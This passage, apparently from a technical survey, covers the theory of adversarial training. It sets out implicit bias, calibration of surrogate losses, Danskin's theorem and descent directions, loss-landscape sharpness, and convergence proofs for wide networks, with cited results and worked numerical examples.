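The length constraint $\|w\|_2 = 1$ in the definition of $u_\varepsilon$ comes from gradient descent, not from the attacker. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. This is gradient descent if size is measured by Euclidean length, and coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, if it is measured by the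 $\ell_1$ norm.

They prove that steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm, with infinitesimally small steps and the exponential loss, maximises the worst attacked score divided by $\|w\|_r$. The limit of coordinate descent ($r=1$) under $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore does not depend on $\varepsilon$, as with gradient descent under $\ell_2$ attacks. On the two points above, coordinate descent converges to $(1,0)$ for every $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac12$. This classifier withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.5 on both points, whereas $(2,1)$ withstands only 0.42.

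To study new data, Tsilivis and colleagues assume that a linear "teacher" $w^*$ labels all inputs robustly, and they bound the robust error of a classifier trained on $m$ examples. The bounds depend on whether the teacher and the inputs are dense, with most of their $d$ coordinates non-zero, or sparse, with only about $k$ non-zero. Up to constants and a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, the main terms under $\ell_\infty$ attacks are:

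| Teacher | Inputs | Coordinate descent ($\ell_1$) | Gradient descent ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\ln d} + \varepsilon d$ | $d + \varepsilon d$ |
| sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\ln d} + \varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd} + \varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | sparse | $d\sqrt{\ln d} + \varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd} + \varepsilon d$ |
| sparse | sparse | $k\sqrt{\ln d} + \varepsilon k$ | $k + \varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |

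When the teacher and the inputs are both sparse, coordinate descent and gradient descent have similar bounds without an attack, but an attack worsens the bound for gradient descent far more. With $k = 4$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the attack term is $4\varepsilon$ for coordinate descent and $200\varepsilon$ for gradient descent. With a dense teacher and sparse inputs, gradient descent has the better bound even under attack, so matching the optimiser to the attack does not always give the better bound.

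In simulations with dense data, the two methods generalised about equally well without an attack. With an attack and few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds predict almost no difference in this case, so they do not explain the largest effect in the simulations. The advantage disappears as $\varepsilon$ approaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, where every choice of norm leads to the same classifier.

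Rewriting the model can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. Writing each weight as $w_j = a_j^2 - b_j^2$ and running gradient descent on $a$ and $b$ leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged but favours a small $\|w\|_1$. Tsilivis and colleagues prove only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising this norm. In their simulations, this model generalised much better under attack than the ordinary linear one.

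### When the radius exceeds the margin

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\gamma$, now measured in the attacker's norm, the robust loss has a finite minimiser. The exponential loss makes this easy to see, because the attack term is the same for every example and factors out:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_i w^\top x_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_*} \;=\; e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\,L(w),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean data. Minimising the robust loss is therefore the same as minimising $\ln L(w) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Every classifier has at least one training point with a signed score of at most $\gamma\|w\|_*$, so this sum is at least $(\varepsilon-\gamma)\|w\|_* - \ln n$. It grows with the weights, and the minimiser $\hat w$ must be finite.

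Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\hat w$ also minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda\|w\|_*, \qquad \lambda = \varepsilon\,L(\hat w).$$

Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the norm, although their formula for the penalty weight $\lambda$ has a superfluous factor of $e^{\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*}$. The trainer cannot set this weight in advance because it depends on the solution. The factorisation holds only for the exponential loss.

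The finite minimiser may be useless. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it is $w = 0$ if no coordinate of the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues analyse is also zero when every feature is non-robust.

A classifier whose weights hover around zero can still have high standard accuracy, because its predictions depend only on the direction of the weights. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studies this with the linear loss $-y\,w^\top x$. Suppose a single feature has mean $\mu y$, with $\mu > 0$ and $\varepsilon > \mu$. On average, a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers a positive weight by $\eta(\varepsilon-\mu)$ and raises a negative one by $\eta(\varepsilon+\mu)$. The upward steps are larger, so the weight needs fewer of them and is positive for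 a share

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\mu}{2\varepsilon}$$

of the time. For $\varepsilon = 1.5\mu$ this is five steps out of six, and for $\varepsilon = 20\mu$ it is 52.5%.

A positive weight gives the best possible standard accuracy on this data. With $\mu = 1$, a standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon = 20$, Hayes's classifier reached 84.06% after 100,000 steps, against a theoretical maximum of 84.13%. The attack moves the mean of the signed feature from 1 to $-19$, so the classifier gets almost every attacked input wrong. Hayes does not claim that it is robust. The standard accuracy also depends on when training stops. With 100 features, the hinge loss and $\varepsilon = 10$, it swung between 0% and 100% during training.

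Hayes did not find the same effect in a deep network. A ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 127/255$ never exceeded 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Hayes therefore warns against drawing conclusions about realistic data from linear classifiers on Gaussian data.

### Learning from noisy labels

Real training data may contain wrong labels, and then even the best linear classifier makes errors. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) studies how close gradient adversarial training gets to OPT, the lowest robust error rate of any linear classifier on the data distribution. The paper makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs.

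With a convex loss such as the logistic loss, adversarial training provably reaches a robust error of order $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$ under $\ell_2$ attacks, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires inputs that are spread out, as Gaussian inputs are, without too much or too little probability near the boundary.

The square root comes from a trade-off in choosing the length of the weight vector. Suppose the best classifier is scaled so that correctly classified inputs farther than $a$ from the boundary have a small loss. The weight vector then has length about $1/a$. Because a convex loss keeps growing as the score gets worse, the wrongly labelled inputs can add about $\text{OPT}/a$ to the loss. Inputs closer than $a$ to the boundary add about $a$. The total is smallest at $a = \sqrt{\text{OPT}}$. If no input lies near the boundary of the best classifier, the trade-off disappears and the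 bound is proportional to $\text{OPT}$.

Zou and colleagues obtain a better bound with a loss that levels off for badly misclassified inputs:

$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases} e^{-z/\varepsilon} & \text{if } z > 0,\\ 2 - e^{z/\varepsilon} & \text{if } z \le 0,\end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the attacked signed score. No input can cost more than 2, however wrong its label. This loss is not convex, but stochastic gradient steps that rescale the weights each time still reach a robust error proportional to OPT under $\ell_2$ attacks.

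| Attack | Convex loss | Non-convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\text{OPT}}$ | OPT |
| $\ell_\infty$, worst case | $d^{1/4}\sqrt{\text{OPT}} + d^{1/2}\,\text{OPT}$ | $d^{1/4}\,\text{OPT}$ |

For $d = 784$ and an OPT of 1%, the $\ell_\infty$ bounds, before constants, are about 81% for convex losses and 5% for non-convex ones. The convex bound is therefore almost useless. The non-convex bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $d^{-3/4}$, about 0.007 here, and the best robust classifier has a clean error of at most order $\varepsilon/d$. All four bounds are upper bounds, so they do not prove that convex losses do worse.

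Random label errors are easier to handle. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) shows that efficient algorithms can learn a robust linear classifier for any $\ell_p$ attack if each label has the same chance of being flipped.

### Can a convex loss find the most robust classifier?

Minimising a convex loss perfectly may still not minimise the robust error rate. A loss is calibrated if, at every input, a score that nearly minimises the expected loss also nearly minimises the expected error. The hinge and logistic losses are calibrated for ordinary classification, but *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for $\ell_2$ robust error and linear classifiers with weights of length 1.

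Consider an input whose label is a fair coin toss. If the classifier gives it the score $a$, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(a) + \phi(-a)\big).$$

For a convex $\phi$, this is smallest at $a = 0$, on the decision boundary. Within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, the attacker can always cause an error, whereas farther away the classifier is right half the time. Minimizing the convex loss therefore gives the worst possible score for robustness. Replacing $\phi$ with its worst case under attack does not help, because for weights of length 1 this only shifts $\phi$ by $\varepsilon$ and leaves it convex.

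*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and to generalised linear models, which pass the linear score through a non-decreasing function and add an offset. For the ReLU networks, the theorem covers the worst-case convex losses that adversarial training uses.

Awasthi and colleagues also show that calibration is not enough to make a loss consistent. A loss is consistent if driving its average to the minimum also drives the robust error rate to its minimum. A linear classifier cannot choose its score separately at each input, so a loss that is minimized by the right score at each input taken alone can still have its lowest average at the wrong classifier. The paper proves, using a distribution on the unit disk with unevenly flipped labels, that no continuous loss of the score,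 convex or not, is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution.

This contradicted the original version of the paper by Bao and colleagues, which claimed that calibration implies consistency. Their corrected version withdraws that claim and corrects the definition of calibration, but the theorem about convex losses still holds. They also add an exception for low noise. The hinge loss is calibrated if the probability of the label 1 stays a fixed distance away from one half at every input. The logistic loss needs a specific minimum distance. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the more likely label must always have a probability above about 52.5%. Convex losses can also be consistent if some linear classifier has a robust error of zero, under the conditions of Awasthi and colleagues. The negative results therefore do not conflict with the convergence theorems for separable data.

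Bao and colleagues compared four losses on nine pairs of MNIST digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The ramp loss, which is flat at both ends and sloped in between, had a lower robust error than the hinge loss on six pairs, and the logistic loss did worst on eight. For 0 versus 1, the robust errors were 3.4% for the ramp loss, 8.7% for the hinge loss and 32.1% for the logistic loss.

Calibration does not explain this ranking. The ramp loss in the experiment had a horizontal shift of 0.5, while the corrected theorem requires a shift between about 0.9 and 1.1 at this radius. The sigmoid loss was calibrated but did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs.

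## Does a gradient step on worst-case inputs reduce the robust loss of a deep network?

For a linear model, a gradient step at the worst-case inputs is a subgradient step on a convex function, so the guarantees of convex optimisation apply. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so without these guarantees, practitioners usually hope that every sufficiently short step lowers the robust loss.

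Let $\delta$ be the worst perturbation for the weights $w$, let $L_\delta$ be the loss with $\delta$ held fixed, and suppose a step moves the weights to $w^+$. The robust loss then changes by

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w^+) - L_{\text{rob}}(w) \;=\; \big[L_\delta(w^+) - L_\delta(w)\big] \;+\; \big[L_{\text{rob}}(w^+) - L_\delta(w^+)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in loss under the old attack, which a short step against the gradient makes negative. The second is the attacker's gain from switching to a new attack, which is never negative. The step reduces the robust loss only if the decrease under the old attack exceeds the attacker's gain.

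### When the worst perturbation is unique

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of a maximum. It requires the set of permitted perturbations to be closed and bounded, and the loss to be differentiable in $w$ for every $\delta$. The loss and its gradient in $w$ must also vary continuously with $w$ and $\delta$ together. Under these conditions, the slope of the robust loss in a direction $h$ is

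$$L_{\text{rob}}'(w; h) \;=\; \max_{\delta \in D(w)} h^\top \nabla L_\delta(w),$$

where $D(w)$ is the set of all worst perturbations at $w$. If there is only one, the robust loss is differentiable at $w$ and its gradient is $\nabla L_\delta(w)$. The trainer can therefore ignore the fact that the attack depends on the weights.

For the loss $L_\delta(w) = w\delta - \delta^2/2$, with both $w$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = w$. The robust loss is therefore $w^2/2$, which has slope $w$. Differentiating $L_\delta(w)$ with respect to $w$ while holding the worst perturbation fixed gives $\delta$, which is also $w$.

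Suppose the weight moves from 0.6 to 0.5. The loss under the old attack falls from 0.18 to 0.12, and the new attack raises it to only 0.125. If the weight moves a tenth as far, to 0.59, the decrease under the old attack shrinks tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.006, but the increase from the new attack shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.00005. This increase is proportional to the square of the step, so a short enough step always lowers the robust loss.

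### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They state in a corollary that if $\delta$ is any worst perturbation, even one of several, and $\nabla L_\delta(w)$ is not zero, then $-\nabla L_\delta(w)$ is a descent direction for the robust loss.

Their proof sets $h = \nabla L_\delta(w)$ in Danskin's formula and finds a slope of at least $\|h\|_2^2$. The robust loss therefore rises along $h$, but it need not fall along $-h$, the direction of the gradient step, because a function with a kink can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss at any learning rate.

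Cevher (2023), a co-author of the paper, gives a short counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*. Let the loss be $w\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so that the robust loss is $|w|$. At $w = 0$, every $\delta$ is a worst-case perturbation. If the trainer picks $\delta = 1$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is 1, and a gradient descent step of any size raises the robust loss.

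In that example the trainer is already at the minimum, where no direction could help. The corollary can also fail where a descent direction exists. Take two weights, a perturbation between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss

$$L_\delta(w) = \delta^2 + (0.5 + 1.5\,\delta)\,w_1 + w_2.$$

At $w = (0,0)$, the worst perturbations are $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$, both with a loss of 1. Their gradients are $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which have an inner product of $-1$. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient moves the weights to $(-0.2, -0.1)$. This lowers the loss at $\delta = 1$ to 0.5 but raises the loss at $\delta = -1$, and therefore the robust loss, to 1.1. A step of the same size against the second gradient also raises the robust loss to 1.1, but one against $(0, 1)$ lowers both losses to 0.9.

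The table compares two trainers. One starts with $\delta = 1$ and then repeatedly attacks and steps, while the other always steps against $(0,1)$.

| Step | Weights, one attack | Robust loss | Weights, along $-(0,1)$ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0, 0)$ | 1.0 | $(0, 0)$ | 1.0 |
| 1 | $(-0.2, -0.1)$ | 1.1 | $(0, -0.1)$ | 0.9 |
| 2 | $(-0.1, -0.2)$ | 0.9 | $(0, -0.2)$ | 0.8 |
| 3 | $(0, -0.3)$ | 0.7 | $(0, -0.3)$ | 0.7 |

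After three steps, both trainers are at the same point. This loss is linear in the weights, so the convex theory guarantees progress in the long run, even though single steps may raise the loss. For a deep network, there is no guarantee that later steps will reverse such an increase.

### How common are ties?

Exact ties between worst-case perturbations with different gradients are rare, because under Danskin's conditions the robust loss has a kink at each such tie, and the weights where it has kinks form a set of zero volume. But a real step has a fixed length, so it can also raise the robust loss when it starts near a tie. If the example above starts at $(0.01, 0)$, the only worst perturbation is $\delta = 1$, and its gradient is the true gradient of the robust loss. Steps smaller than 0.03 lower the loss, but a step of 0.1 raises it from 1.02 to 1.09.

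Near-ties in loss between different perturbations seem to be common in image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* also shows perturbations that stay well apart although their losses are similar.

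Near-ties are harmful only if the gradients with respect to the weights conflict, as $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ do. If all the attacks on an image have roughly the same gradient, a descent step on any one of them will also lower the loss on the others. One cannot tell from the distances between perturbations whether their gradients conflict.

### A corrected direction

Danskin's formula also shows how to find a direction that reduces the robust loss. The best direction of length 1 makes the largest of the competing slopes as negative as possible. It points opposite to the shortest weighted average of the gradients at the worst perturbations. In the example, the weighted averages form the line segment from $(2,1)$ to $(-1,1)$, and the shortest is $(0,1)$. If the shortest average is zero, as for $|w|$ at $w = 0$, no descent direction exists.

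Latorre and colleagues call their method Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). A network can have infinitely many worst perturbations, so DDi uses a finite collection of attacks. Each update therefore requires more computation than in ordinary PGD training.

Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and made training more stable. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a network's hidden values using statistics of the current batch. PGD training still did better with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which are standard in image classifiers. They write that current theory cannot explain this.

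A later study of text classifiers casts doubt on whether better descent directions explain another apparent success of DDi. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews, then attacked it with TextFooler, a program that replaces words in the input. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% after ordinary training, 19.9% after PGD training and 56.5% after DDi training.

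Raina and colleagues traced the gain to a side feature of DDi, the rescaling of each gradient to a standard length. With the same rescaling, PGD training reached 58.0%, and even training without an attack reached 47.2%. The rescaling made the models almost 100% confident in every prediction. TextFooler looks for words whose replacement lowers the model's confidence, so it gets little guidance when the confidence hardly changes. Artificially raising the ordinary model's confidence, without retraining, brought its accuracy under attack to 54.4%. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the models before attacking them. The study leaves open how much the rescaling contributed to the results on CIFAR-10.

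### Approximate attacks

Danskin's theorem assumes that the trainer has found a worst perturbation, but PGD on a deep network may stop at a weaker one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but says that adversarial training seems to work in practice.

Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds on a smaller region where the perturbation PGD found is the worst one. If no other perturbation in that region is equally bad, a gradient step lowers the worst-case loss over the region. This improves robustness to the attacks PGD can find, but the full robust loss may be higher and may change differently.

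A poor attack can stop training. Consider a single ReLU unit with output $\max(0, wx)$, a target of 0 and half the squared error as the loss. Let $w = 1$, $x = -0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the attacker can choose any input between $-1.5$ and $0.5$. The worst input is 0.5, where the loss is 0.125 and its gradient with respect to the weight is 0.25. For any negative input, the loss and its gradients are zero, so PGD cannot move from a negative starting point. A random start is negative three times out of four, and the gradient used for training is then zero although the robust loss is positive.

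Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give the same general warning about gradients at poor attacks. They also measured how many iterations strong attacks take to find their best perturbation, using 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. The number varied widely between images, and the default limits in AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, often stopped the search too early. Even limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations were sometimes too low. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps, which is consistent with these results if the later improvements are small.

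### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks also violate the theorem's smoothness condition, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps where its input is zero. Mądry and colleagues don't expect this to cause problems, because the set of points where the loss has no gradient has zero volume, so training should never hit one exactly.

That argument is weaker when an attacker chooses the input. Two ReLU units can compute $|w - \delta|$, so a network can have the loss $L_\delta(w) = 1 - |w-\delta|$. If $w$ and $\delta$ are both between $-1$ and $1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = w$, which is at the kink. The robust loss is therefore 1 for every $w$, and moving the weight cannot reduce it. But an attack that lands slightly below $w$ produces a gradient of $-1$, and one that lands slightly above produces a gradient of $1$, so training moves the weight back and forth anyway. The example does not show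 how often attacks on real networks end up at such points.

### How the gradient changes as the radius grows

Even with smooth activations, the robust loss can have kinks where the worst perturbation jumps. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), bound the size of these jumps. Suppose the gradient in the weights changes by at most $A$ per unit of change in the weights and by at most $B$ per unit of change in the input. Then for any two weight vectors $w$ and $v$,

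$$\|\nabla L_{\text{rob}}(w) - \nabla L_{\text{rob}}(v)\| \;\le\; A\,\|w - v\| + 2\varepsilon B.$$

The last term does not shrink as $w$ and $v$ get closer. Two permitted perturbations can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the gradient by up to $2\varepsilon B$.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $\ln(1+e^{wx})$ at $x = 1$. Under attack, the loss becomes $\ln(1 + e^{w + \varepsilon|w|})$, which has a kink at $w = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the slope jumps from $0.2$ to $0.8$ at the kink. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it jumps from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, so the kink is now the minimum. Gradient descent with a constant step size then keeps crossing it, as in the one-feature SVM example.

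They also prove that when stochastic gradient descent takes small steps over a long run, the probability that the gradient of the robust loss is larger than $\gamma\varepsilon B$ is less than $4/(\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4)$ for $\gamma \ge 2$. At $\gamma = 4$, this limit is one third. The corresponding bound without an attacker forces the gradient to zero, whereas this one allows gradients that never shrink to zero. It is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that such gradients occur.

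Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, networks with a larger radius had smaller gradients, and their weights moved away from their starting values more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was close to zero for ordinary training ($\varepsilon = 0$) but grew with the radius, so the weights of the adversarially trained networks had not settled when training ended. The networks trained with a larger radius also ended at points of higher curvature.

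They connect the slow start with ReLU units that are off for every input. Adversarial training favours these units because their output never changes, which makes them perfectly robust. If every unit in a layer is off for every input, the network gives the same output for all inputs and the earlier layers receive no gradient. This is one way a narrow network can become a constant classifier under a strong attack.

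The large gradients at the end of training are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues measured them on small random batches, so some of their size may be sampling noise. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces gradients with higher variance as well as a larger norm, which slows the usual momentum-based optimiser. *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training* derives a possible cause from a simplified model in which a multi-step attack exponentially increases the influence of inputs that already have large gradients.

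As a practical remedy, Liu and colleagues vary the radius $\varepsilon$, starting small, increasing it, and then repeating the cycle. This gave better robust accuracy than a fixed radius without extra computation, and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

### Curvature in full-batch training

Feng and Paudice removed the sampling noise by training on all the data at every step. They measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of the weights, with the current attacks held fixed.

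For a given step size, sharpness determines whether gradient descent converges on a parabola. If the loss is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The weight shrinks if the sharpness $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$ and grows without limit if it is above. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in ordinary full-batch training of deep networks, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hover there, which they named the edge of stability.

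Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, from a simple fully connected one to a vision transformer, with squared error. Adversarial training began in the same way, with rising sharpness. The sharpness then started to oscillate and drifted down to well below $2/\eta$. The pattern was similar for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

One possible explanation for the decline in sharpness is that the training data change at every step. To test this, Feng and Paudice replaced the attacks on a convolutional network with small random perturbations, also redrawn at every step. The sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so changing the data at every step is not enough to produce the decline.

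Feng and Paudice reproduce the effect in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $b(a+\delta)$ when the right answer is 0. Without an attacker, the prediction is perfect if either weight is zero. From the starting points they study, gradient descent ends at $a = 0$ with a large $b$, where the sharpness is $b^2$ and close to $2/\eta$. With an attacker, $a = 0$ is not enough, because the attacker can still push the prediction to $\varepsilon b$, so training must bring $b$ to zero. The sharpness when $b = 0$ is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$, and they prove that $a$ ends up no larger than order $\sqrt\eta$, provided that $\eta$ is small enough. The final sharpness is then of order $\eta + \varepsilon^2$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 0.02, before constants, compared with 200 at the edge of stability.

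The falling sharpness seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found higher curvature at larger radii, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Liu and colleagues used small batches and the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, whose curvature shrinks as a network becomes confident in correct answers. Networks reach that confidence more easily in ordinary training than in training under a strong attack. The curvature of the squared error does not vanish even when the network fits the data perfectly.

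On a smooth loss, a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss if the curvature stays below $2/\eta$ along the step. Low sharpness late in adversarial training therefore suggests that steps there lower the loss under the old attack. Sharpness is measured with the attacks held fixed, so it does not measure how much the attacker can raise the loss by switching to new ones.

### How often the missing guarantee matters

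Failed steps do not seem to prevent progress over a whole training run, since Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training data fall steadily. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply each time they reduced the step size. This could mean that the weights had been jumping across kinks or narrow valleys, but sampling noise produces the same pattern in ordinary training. Cevher helped disprove the corollary but tells students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

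The strongest evidence for this view is that DDi did not beat PGD on standard ReLU networks with batch normalisation. If bad directions were the main obstacle there, DDi should have helped, because it is designed to avoid them. But DDi relies on approximate attacks and on a theory that assumes smoothness, so this result is only indirect evidence.

The robust loss can fall over the course of training even if many individual steps raise it, so the overall trend doesn't show how often steps fail. In the two-weight example, the first step raised the loss and the next two made up for it. Counting the failures would require attacking the same examples strongly before and after each update, and even then a stronger attack might change the count.

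## What has been proved about adversarial training of neural networks?

A single gradient step can raise a deep network's robust loss, but researchers have still proved results about whole training runs. The earliest proofs concern very wide networks, whose weights change so little during training that the output stays almost linear in the weights. Later proofs cover networks whose weights change enough for the network to learn new features.

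### Why wide networks are almost linear

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(w,x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x),$$

where each output weight $a_r$ stays fixed at $1$ or $-1$, the input has length 1, and training changes only the hidden weights $w_r$. Suppose the slope of the activation function $\sigma$ is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most $C$. If training moves the hidden weights by a total Euclidean distance of at most $R$, the linear approximation around the start has an error of at most

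$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m \frac{C}{2}\,\|\Delta w_r\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{CR^2}{2\sqrt m}.$$

The linear part can still change the output by up to $R$, however wide the network is. With $R = 10$, $C = 1$ and a million units, the output can change by up to 10 while the linear approximation is off by at most 0.05. In this setting, called the lazy regime, a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights for any fixed set of attacked inputs.

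### Adversarial training as online learning

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) combines this near-convexity with an argument from online learning. In each round of online learning, a learner chooses weights $w_t$, an opponent then chooses a loss function, and the learner incurs that loss and takes a gradient step. In adversarial training, the opponent's choice is $L_{\delta_t}$, the average loss under the attack computed against $w_t$.

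The learner's regret is the total it has paid minus what some fixed weights $v$ would have paid in the same rounds. For convex losses with gradients no longer than $G$, tracking the distance to $v$ works as it did for linear models and gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T} L_{\delta_t}(w_t) \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t<T} L_{\delta_t}(v) + \frac{\|w_0-v\|_2^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

Each $\delta_t$ is a permitted perturbation against $v$, so $L_{\delta_t}(v)$ is at most $L_{\text{rob}}(v)$. The average attacked loss during training is therefore at most the robust loss of $v$ plus two terms that the trainer can make small. The loss in the best round is no higher than this average.

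This argument does not require $\delta_t$ to be the worst perturbation, and it allows the attack to change abruptly when the weights change slightly. It therefore still applies when several perturbations are equally bad or when the attack misses the worst one, both of which cause problems for arguments based on Danskin's theorem.

For a deep ReLU network with $H$ trained layers, Gao and colleagues add a projection step. Whenever a layer has moved more than $R/\sqrt m$ from its start, the trainer moves it back to that distance. To get within $\tau$ of the best robust loss in this region, they need a width of at least order

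$$\max\left(\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7},\; d^2\right)$$

and order $R^2H^2/\tau^2$ steps, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For $R = 1$, $H = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is about 650 billion units per layer but only 400 steps, before constants. For one hidden layer and a smooth activation, they need no projection, and a width of order $R^4/\tau^2$ is enough. This is the width at which the linear approximation error above falls to order $\tau$.

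The result compares two different losses:

$$\min_{t} L_{\delta_t}(w_t) \;\le\; \min_{v \text{ near the start}} L_{\text{rob}}(v) + \tau.$$

The left side uses the training attack, whereas the right side uses the worst attack. If the training attack leaves every input unchanged, the theorem holds but bounds only the ordinary training loss. If the training attack is PGD, the theorem guarantees that, in the best round, the network has low loss on training data perturbed by that same PGD attack.

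### Is there a robust network near the start?

The bound is useful only if some network with weights near their initial values has a low robust loss. To show that one exists, Gao and colleagues assume that a kernel machine can fit every permitted perturbation of every training input. The machine uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime. A wide enough network with weights near their initial values can then approximate the kernel machine, but the required width can grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

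They also show that robust fitting needs more capacity than ordinary fitting. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Some classes with VC dimension of order $n\ln n$ can fit any $n$ points, but any class that can robustly fit every set of $n$ suitably separated points has VC dimension at least of order $nd$.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove the exponential dependence on $d$ for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that all training inputs have length 1 and lie at least $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta > 2\varepsilon$. They then build a robust function

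$$f^*(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i^\top x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near another training input.

To see how hard $q$ is to build, note that $x_i^\top x = 1 - \tfrac12\|x_i-x\|_2^2$ for vectors of length 1. A perturbed version of $x_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ away from $x_i$, so the inner product is at least $1-\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. A perturbed version of any other training input is at least $\Delta-\varepsilon$ away, so the inner product is at most $1-\tfrac12(\Delta-\varepsilon)^2$. The polynomial must therefore rise from 0 to 1 within a gap of

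$$\tfrac12\big((\Delta-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big) = \tfrac12\,\Delta(\Delta-2\varepsilon).$$

A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree, and therefore a wider network. With $g = \Delta(\Delta-2\varepsilon)$, a width polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\tau)^{1/g}$ is sufficient. The number of steps is also polynomial in $(n/\tau)^{1/g}$, and no projection is necessary.

Whether this is practical depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 1,000 random inputs in many dimensions, Zhang and colleagues' setting gives $\Delta \approx 1.22$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the quantity $(n/\tau)^{1/g}$ is about 800. If the closest two inputs are only 0.2 apart, it is $10^{200}$. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, they found that at most a very small fraction had a very close neighbour. They suggest leaving such images out and counting them as errors.

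### The objection to lazy training

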